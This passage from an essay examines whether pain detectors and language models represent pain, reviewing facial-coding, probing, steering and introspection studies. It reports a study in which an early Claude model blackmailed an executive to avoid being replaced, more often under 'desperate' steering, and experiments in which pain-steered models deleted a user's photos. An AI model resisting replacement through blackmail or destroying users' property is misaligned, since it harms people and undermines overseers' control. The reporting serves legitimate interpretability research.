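### New patients, new pains and still faces

A detector can do well by memorising the individuals it was trained on. To rule this out, the SHIC-XE team always tested the classifier on a horse that was not in its training videos. That shows whether it works on a new horse with the same kind of pain, but a vet also needs it to work on kinds of pain it wasn't trained on.

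Horses with mild orthopaedic pain show only subtle, occasional signs of it, so even experts have trouble labelling the videos. *Sharing Pain* (2021) therefore trained a model on horses with short-lived experimental pain, where the labels are clearer, and applied it to horses with orthopaedic pain. Training on the first kind of pain could help the model recognise the second. The two groups had different things wrong with them, so this is some evidence that the model had learned more than the effects of one procedure. But both groups were also uncomfortable and perhaps stressed, so the model may have transferred what it had learned about stress.

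In people, the patients who most need a detector are often unlike those in the training videos. Babak Taati and colleagues found in 2019 that software for placing points on the face was less accurate for older adults with dementia than for those without it. If the first stage of a detector puts the brow in the wrong place, the later stages are unlikely to classify the expression correctly. We also can't tell from 61 patients in Beijing, or 45 students and other young adults at Rutgers, how well a method would work for infants or for people with darker skin.

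PainChek, an Australian phone app already in use for dementia, combines software that looks for nine facial movements with a checklist that a carer fills in about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. In 2017 Mustafa Atee and colleagues tested an earlier version on 40 care-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. Its scores had a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect) with the Abbey Pain Scale, which is also a checklist that an observer fills in. That is a strong result for the app as a whole, but much of the agreement could come from people noticing the same groans and guarded limbs for both checklists, so we can learn little from it about what the facial software contributes.

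According to Cole, Cori Espelien, who is developing the University of Virginia software, is still working on its accuracy and wants to collect data in real clinical settings. Volunteers can demonstrate the idea by plunging a hand into ice and watching how their faces move. Unlike these healthy volunteers, the intubated patients the software is meant to help have a tube and tape across part of the face and may be sedated.

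A system that works only from facial movement can't detect pain in a patient whose face can't move. Heart rate and other bodily signals are still available when a patient has had a muscle-blocking drug, but Torres and Elsayed's proposal doesn't help here because it uses the face as a substitute for heart measurements, whereas these patients need heart measurements as a substitute for the face. They also need a detector that treats a still face differently once it has the drug chart, which a system that has only received video can't do.

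### Who learns the new cues?

On Buckner's theory, a detector would have a better claim to represent pain if it learned new cues, stopped using misleading ones and combined the cues it had. Existing systems do best at combining cues, which is hard because the same movements appear in different expressions. In *Pain and Disgust*, Kunz, Peter and colleagues (2013) used heat to cause pain and pictures to cause disgust in 60 people. Nearly the same individual movements appeared in both, but in different strengths and combinations. People in pain mostly tightened the muscles around their eyes, sometimes also drawing their brows together.

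On the ward of 100 patients, six people grimaced because they had swallowed something bitter. A detector that responded to any single movement, such as a lowered brow, would probably keep confusing them with people in pain. One that weighed the movements together might tell them apart, but it would still be responding only to facial expressions.

Engineers sometimes decide in advance how a system will combine cues. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a system for sheep that links the eyes, ears and nose in a network and gives more weight to connections between parts that are close together. This is meant to imitate how trained people use a scale for sheep's faces. But the weighting is based on anatomy and doesn't require the system to treat a drooping ear and a tight eye as signs of the same thing, which it would have to do to pass the combination test.

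Engineers also remove many of the misleading cues themselves. *Equine Pain Behavior Classification via Self-Supervised Disentangled Pose Representation* describes a program that learned to separate a horse's posture from its coat and surroundings. A second program then learned to detect pain from the posture alone. It was right 60 per cent of the time, better than human experts but still not very good. Its designers already knew that stalls are a bad guide to pain and kept that information out, so the program didn't have to learn to ignore them.

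Researchers also tend to choose the new cues that pain detectors use. Tech4Animals' *Horses Archives* summarises a 2026 study that ignored facial expressions and used a vision-language model, which can describe what is in a video, to work out how long hospitalised horses spent resting, feeding and moving. From these times, a classifier distinguished horses in pain from the others with 80 per cent accuracy. Horses hide signs of pain when people are nearby, so a record of their whole day could reveal what a short video of the face misses. But the researchers chose to measure feeding and resting, and no face-reading system added these cues by itself after missing pain in stoical horses.

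Together, the researchers and their programs behave much more like Buckner's learner than any of the programs does alone. When they discover that a detector has been using the background, they remove the background, and when faces prove unreliable, they try posture or daily routine. Those changes make sense only as attempts to detect pain better. A sceptic can say that this is because the researchers were thinking about pain and using the programs as instruments. To answer the sceptic, engineers would have to let a detector find its own mistakes and see which cues it adopted and dropped without their help.

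## What do language models represent when someone describes pain?

Language models learn about pain from what people write about it, including first-hand accounts by people in pain, medical notes, novels and the complaints of malingerers. Most of this text has no label showing who was really in pain. An internal record of how much a patient hurts might still help a model predict the patient's next words, much as an internal record of the board helped a model predict Othello moves.

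Researchers can study what a model represents by reading and altering its internal states. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict something from the activations alone, such as whether a sentence describes pain. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can use steering, which means adding a pattern to the activations while the model is running and seeing whether its output changes.

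### Rating pain from a description

Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models*, asked the language model GPT-4 to rate 43 accounts by people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes long-lasting, widespread pain. GPT-4 gave each account one score from 0 to 10 for severity and another for disability. A psychologist and a physiotherapist had already scored the same accounts. The table shows root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large disagreements:

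| Comparison | Severity | Disability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the experts' average | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| The same guess every time (the experts' overall mean) | 1.45 | 1.98 |
| One expert with the other | 1.15 | 1.56 |

GPT-4's ratings were about as close to the experts' average as the experts' ratings were to each other. But on severity, GPT-4 was only a quarter of a point better than a program that gave every patient the same score. It also rated severity about 0.7 points higher than the experts did and rarely gave a score of 5 or below.

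The experts scored the severity "conveyed in each participant text", so GPT-4 was tested against a judgement about the writing. If a stoical patient had understated her pain, a low score would have counted as correct. The patients' own questionnaires on how fibromyalgia affected them provide a partial check. At GPT-4's default setting, its severity scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the questionnaires, compared with 0.41 for the experts' scores. That is encouraging, although a questionnaire is another report by the same patient.

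Newer tests give mixed results. *A scoping review of applications of natural language processing* describes a study in which Llama-3.3-70B analysed interviews with 11 people in chronic pain. The model's F1 score was only 0.53 for labelling the emotional tone of their statements and 0.31 for sorting them into standard categories of health and functioning.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, began with six short emergency cases that included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9/10. They asked four models to assess the patient's "true pain". Two returned the patient's number every time, and the other two did so in 83 and 61 per cent of their answers. Copying a patient's own score is often sensible, but a program that searched for a number followed by "/10" would do the same.

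Young and Matthews then replaced the rating with a description of behaviour, such as pacing or lying still in a dark room. The models still gave different scores to different cases, with averages between 7.1 and 7.8. No case contained both a rating and a description of behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do if the two conflicted, for example if a stoic paced the room but rated the pain at 2.

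Young and Matthews also tested whether language models copy the prejudices of the people they learn from. American clinicians have long undertreated pain in patients from racial and ethnic minorities. If the labelling argument is right, a network trained on their opinions would rate those patients' pain too low. Young and Matthews gave 17 models the same cases, changing only the patient's race and sex, or a name that suggested them. No difference remained statistically significant after correction for the total number of comparisons. When 14 of the models assessed another 50 cases, written by a clinician, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points. Later training may have suppressed a bias that the models had picked up from text, but their ratings don't simply reproduce the average clinician's opinion.

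### Emotion concepts in Claude

A model's rating doesn't show how the model arrived at it. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, looked for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 (summarised in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, 2026). They asked the model to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, including "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They then fed the stories back into the model and extracted the pattern of activations typical of each emotion, which they called an emotion vector.

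In one test, a user says they have taken a certain dose of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large amounts, and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose towards a lethal one, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Since only the number changed, the model was responding to more than frightening words.

Steering the model with these vectors also changed its behaviour. In one scenario, Claude is managing a company's email when it learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22 per cent of trials. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering it towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72 per cent, while steering it the other way reduced it to zero.

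To recognise someone else's emotion, a model has to distinguish it from any state of its own. The "desperate" vector became active when Claude read the executive's pleading emails, and again when it reasoned about its own situation. Anthropic describes the vectors as mostly "local", meaning they encode the emotion most relevant to what the model is about to write. When Claude writes a story, for example, they track the character's emotions.

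*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) reports that the study also found separate representations for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The present-speaker vectors overlapped with those from third-person stories. The model seems to apply one idea of fear to different people, which is roughly what Evans's generality constraint would require, while the two-output pain classifier in Beijing had nothing comparable.

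Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Claude has what Anthropic calls "functional emotions". They argue that emotions both help a creature interpret its situation and reorganise how it deals with that situation, as when fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They find partial evidence of the first function in Claude, but they think its emotion vectors influence the output in the same way as any other feature of the context, without reorganising anything. They add that human emotions don't have consistent signatures in the brain, so a vector that is the same every time looks to them more like a learned concept of fear than like fear.

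This criticism only slightly weakens the idea that a model can recognise emotions in others, since attributing a feeling to someone doesn't require sharing it. If Goldenberg and Gross are right, Claude has the concept of an emotion without the emotion itself, which is what a machine without feelings would need to recognise pain.

### Pain without the word, and injury without pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for pain itself in 25 openly available models. They used the word broadly, to cover grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values and repeated failure as well as physical pain. Their main set had 100 sentences about painful situations and 100 controls about fear, anger or disgust, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. For each model they calculated:

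direction = average activations for pain sentences − average activations for control sentences

They then removed the patterns that varied most among the control sentences. This left a "pain axis", and a sentence's score is how far its activations lie along it. A randomly chosen new pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen new control between 91 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

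Some of the sentences imply pain without mentioning it, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Another set describes injuries but states that the person feels no pain, like the patient with the numb wound. These painless-injury sentences scored between −0.4 and +0.3, on a scale where ordinary pain sentences averaged about +0.7 to +0.9. They scored lower than the pain sentences in every model, but higher than the other controls. The axis therefore responds more to pain than to injury, though injury has some effect on it.

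Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, showed that a much simpler method can pass some of the same tests. The method gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, then averages the lists for all the words in a sentence, ignoring their order. With these averages, pain sentences scored above controls 85 to 88 per cent of the time, and injuries described as painless scored well below pain sentences. The language models did better, especially at separating pain from intense pleasure, where the word averages reached only 66 to 71 per cent.

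So a probe's success doesn't show that a model represents pain, because descriptions of pain share a vocabulary. Words such as "knife" and "slices" are to the model what a lowered brow is to a camera. Sentences that use the same words to describe different facts would be a better test:

- His back was killing him, but he told the nurse that he was fine.
- He was fine, but he told the nurse that his back was killing him.

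The first man is a stoic and the second is a malingerer. Both sentences contain the same words, so any method that averages the words gives both the same score. A state that represents the man's pain should be more active for the stoic, whereas one that represents complaints should be more active for the malingerer. Tagliabue and colleagues' categories include pain that nobody mentions and pain that someone denies, but not feigned complaints.

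### Whose pain?

Tagliabue and colleagues also measured the axis during 420 short conversations. In some, a user insulted, threatened or manipulated the model. In others, the user was grieving, in crisis or in physical pain, and the rest were neutral. The researchers read the activations just before the model's reply. The table gives average scores, in standard deviations above or below the average conversation:

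| Conversation | Pain axis | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| User suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

Conversations with users in physical pain, such as from a kidney stone or a broken arm, had the lowest pain score of the 21 types, at −1.43. Ranking patients by this axis would therefore place someone with a kidney stone below someone making small talk. Vocabulary may partly explain this result, since word averages also gave these conversations low scores.

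A model can have a state that responds to harm aimed at itself without representing another person's pain. The fear and negative-emotion scores suggest that the models register a user's distress, but they don't show that the models represent it as pain.

"The knife slices into my finger" scores high while a user's complaint about a kidney stone scores low, even though both are in the first person and neither is about the model. The scores could differ because of who speaks next. After "I feel:", the model has to continue the injured person's words, but after the user's complaint it has to write the assistant's reply. The axis might therefore represent the pain of whoever is about to speak.

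Tagliabue and colleagues tested this by having the assistant insult the user and reading the activations just before the user's reply. Harm aimed at the user scored +0.46, almost the same as harm aimed at the model had scored before the roles were swapped. The result changed little when they gave the model the identity of a nurse, a talking dog or a teapot. They don't regard these tests as conclusive, partly because they can't tell whether a model takes on such an identity. But the results fit Anthropic's finding that emotion vectors mostly reflect emotions relevant to what the model is about to write. If this is right, a model may represent a patient's pain while predicting the patient's words and largely stop doing so when it answers.

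Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found that the answer also depends on which part of the network is examined. In three models, Ferrara built one pain direction from first-person sentences and another from matched third-person sentences. The two directions were similar, with cosines between 0.63 and 0.73 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). First-person pain moved the activations about twice as far along the first-person direction as third-person pain did. Most of what the direction captures is therefore common to first-person and third-person pain, and the rest depends on who is hurting.

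Ferrara then compared the same insults aimed at the assistant, at a coworker and at the user. Insults aimed at the assistant had the largest effect in some early and middle layers, but those aimed at other people did in most later layers. Calling the axis the model's representation of its own pain would therefore be too simple, and a different layer might be a better place to look for a representation of another person's pain.

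### A state that the model doesn't report

Tagliabue and colleagues also steered models with the pain axis. As they increased the steering strength, the models responded to neutral prompts with vague discomfort and then with statements such as "I am a failure", but almost never mentioned a hurting body. The researchers then gave a choice between two buttons to versions of Qwen 2.5 that they had trained to stop automatically denying that they had feelings. When one button deleted the user's family photos and the other turned on a desk lamp, the 32-billion-parameter version never deleted the photos without steering. It deleted them in 83 per cent of trials when steered towards pain, compared with 10 per cent for sadness and 8 per cent for random patterns of the same size.

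Steering the model along the axis changes its behaviour, but not in the way we would expect if the axis represented pain. The steered model pressed a button offering relief from pain with no downside in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 86 per cent for the unsteered model. Steering may just have disrupted the model's avoidance of harm. The experiment also tested only the model's choices about its own state and other people's property, not whether the axis plays any part in judging whether someone else is hurt.

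Asking a model might reveal what a state represents. Ferrara tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, testing the Qwen models with and without Tagliabue and colleagues' extra training. Ferrara added the pain direction to each model's activations while it did neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed. The possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing.

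Ferrara used three controls. In the first, a sham trial, Ferrara added nothing. In the second, Ferrara added a random pattern that disrupted the output as much as the pain direction did. In the third, Ferrara removed the pain direction and showed the model the answer it had written under steering. This tested whether the model could detect a problem just by reading its own strange text.

The models almost never reported the pain. The smaller ones gave 52,920 reports. In 106 of the 108 combinations of emotion, dose, wording and model, no model named the added emotion with the state present in any trial unless it also named it from the text alone. The larger Qwen model named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. Keeping the direction active while the model answered made little difference at about the dose Tagliabue and colleagues had used, and no model then named pain in more than 1.9 per cent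 of trials.

Yet a probe reading the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 to 77 per cent from the altered text alone. After further training on 80 tasks, the models could correctly name the added state in all 40 new tasks. They had evidently been able to report the state but had not learned to do so. The added direction also changed their behaviour, much as in Tagliabue and colleagues' experiment.

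A model's own explanations are poor evidence of what it represents when someone describes pain. A chatbot may say "I can tell you're in pain" without having any internal representation of the user's pain. It may also have a representation that influences its advice even when it doesn't mention pain.

Two of Ferrara's other controls come closer to testing whether a model recognises pain in others. In one, an unsteered model judged the emotional tone of answers that a steered model had written at the highest dose, as if a stranger had written them. It identified pain in 15 to 79 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, and most of the Qwen models chose sadness more often than pain. In the other, a steered model judged a neutral passage by someone else. Llama identified pain in that passage 38 per cent of the time, about as often as it reported pain in itself.

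The Llama result suggests that a single direction can affect judgements about oneself and about others. However, the highest dose often made the models ramble about worthlessness, and the Qwen models rarely found pain in the neutral passage. Responses from a model that can barely answer the question are weak evidence of how it normally judges other people.

### What is the direction about?

Examining a network's internals can help distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. A probe could show whether the network trained on twenty nurses' scores estimates the patient's pain before adjusting for the nurse. If researchers changed that estimate and the predicted scores for all twenty nurses shifted in the same direction, that would be evidence that the network uses the estimate.

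But by the covariation argument, finding a direction doesn't show what it represents. Researchers find the direction because it correlates with their own sorting of sentences into "pain" and "not pain". It will correlate just as well with anything else that separates those sentences, such as vocabulary or tone.

The pain direction also depends on what researchers compare pain with. When Tagliabue and colleagues subtracted all the controls, including sentences about fear and anger, the pain direction had a cosine of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. When they compared every emotion with neutral sentences instead, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Barenholtz found the same pattern in word averages. The small overlap with fear was partly due to the method, though some difference between pain and fear remained.

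Zare discusses four standards that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for deciding whether a model's internal state is a representation. Decoding the state should give accurate answers, the state should be coherent, the same decoding method should work across topics, and the model should use the state. Zare argues that accuracy has no direct equivalent for emotions, because an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true. That is reasonable for emotions a model might have itself, but a judgement that someone else is in pain can be true or false, so researchers can apply all four standards to it.

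Researchers could begin with pairs like the stoic and the malingerer, then check that the direction they find also works for patients in different situations. A text could describe a patient lying motionless after surgery on a muscle-blocking drug, and researchers could change only the dose of painkiller, as in the Tylenol test. They could then alter the direction and ask the model what the patient is doing and whether the patient needs morphine. If only the answer about morphine changed, it would be hard to argue that the direction represents pain behaviour. The experiment would also need patients who are frightened or injured but not in pain, for the same reason as the tests based on Buckner's theory.

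Even then, a model could pass the test on written cases by tracking what the narrator asserts and ignoring what the characters claim. In "He was fine, but he told the nurse that his back was killing him", the narrator states that the man is not in pain. A patient's conversation with a chatbot has no narrator, so researchers would also have to test the direction on real conversations, where the only evidence that a complaint is false may be that it doesn't fit the rest of what the patient says.
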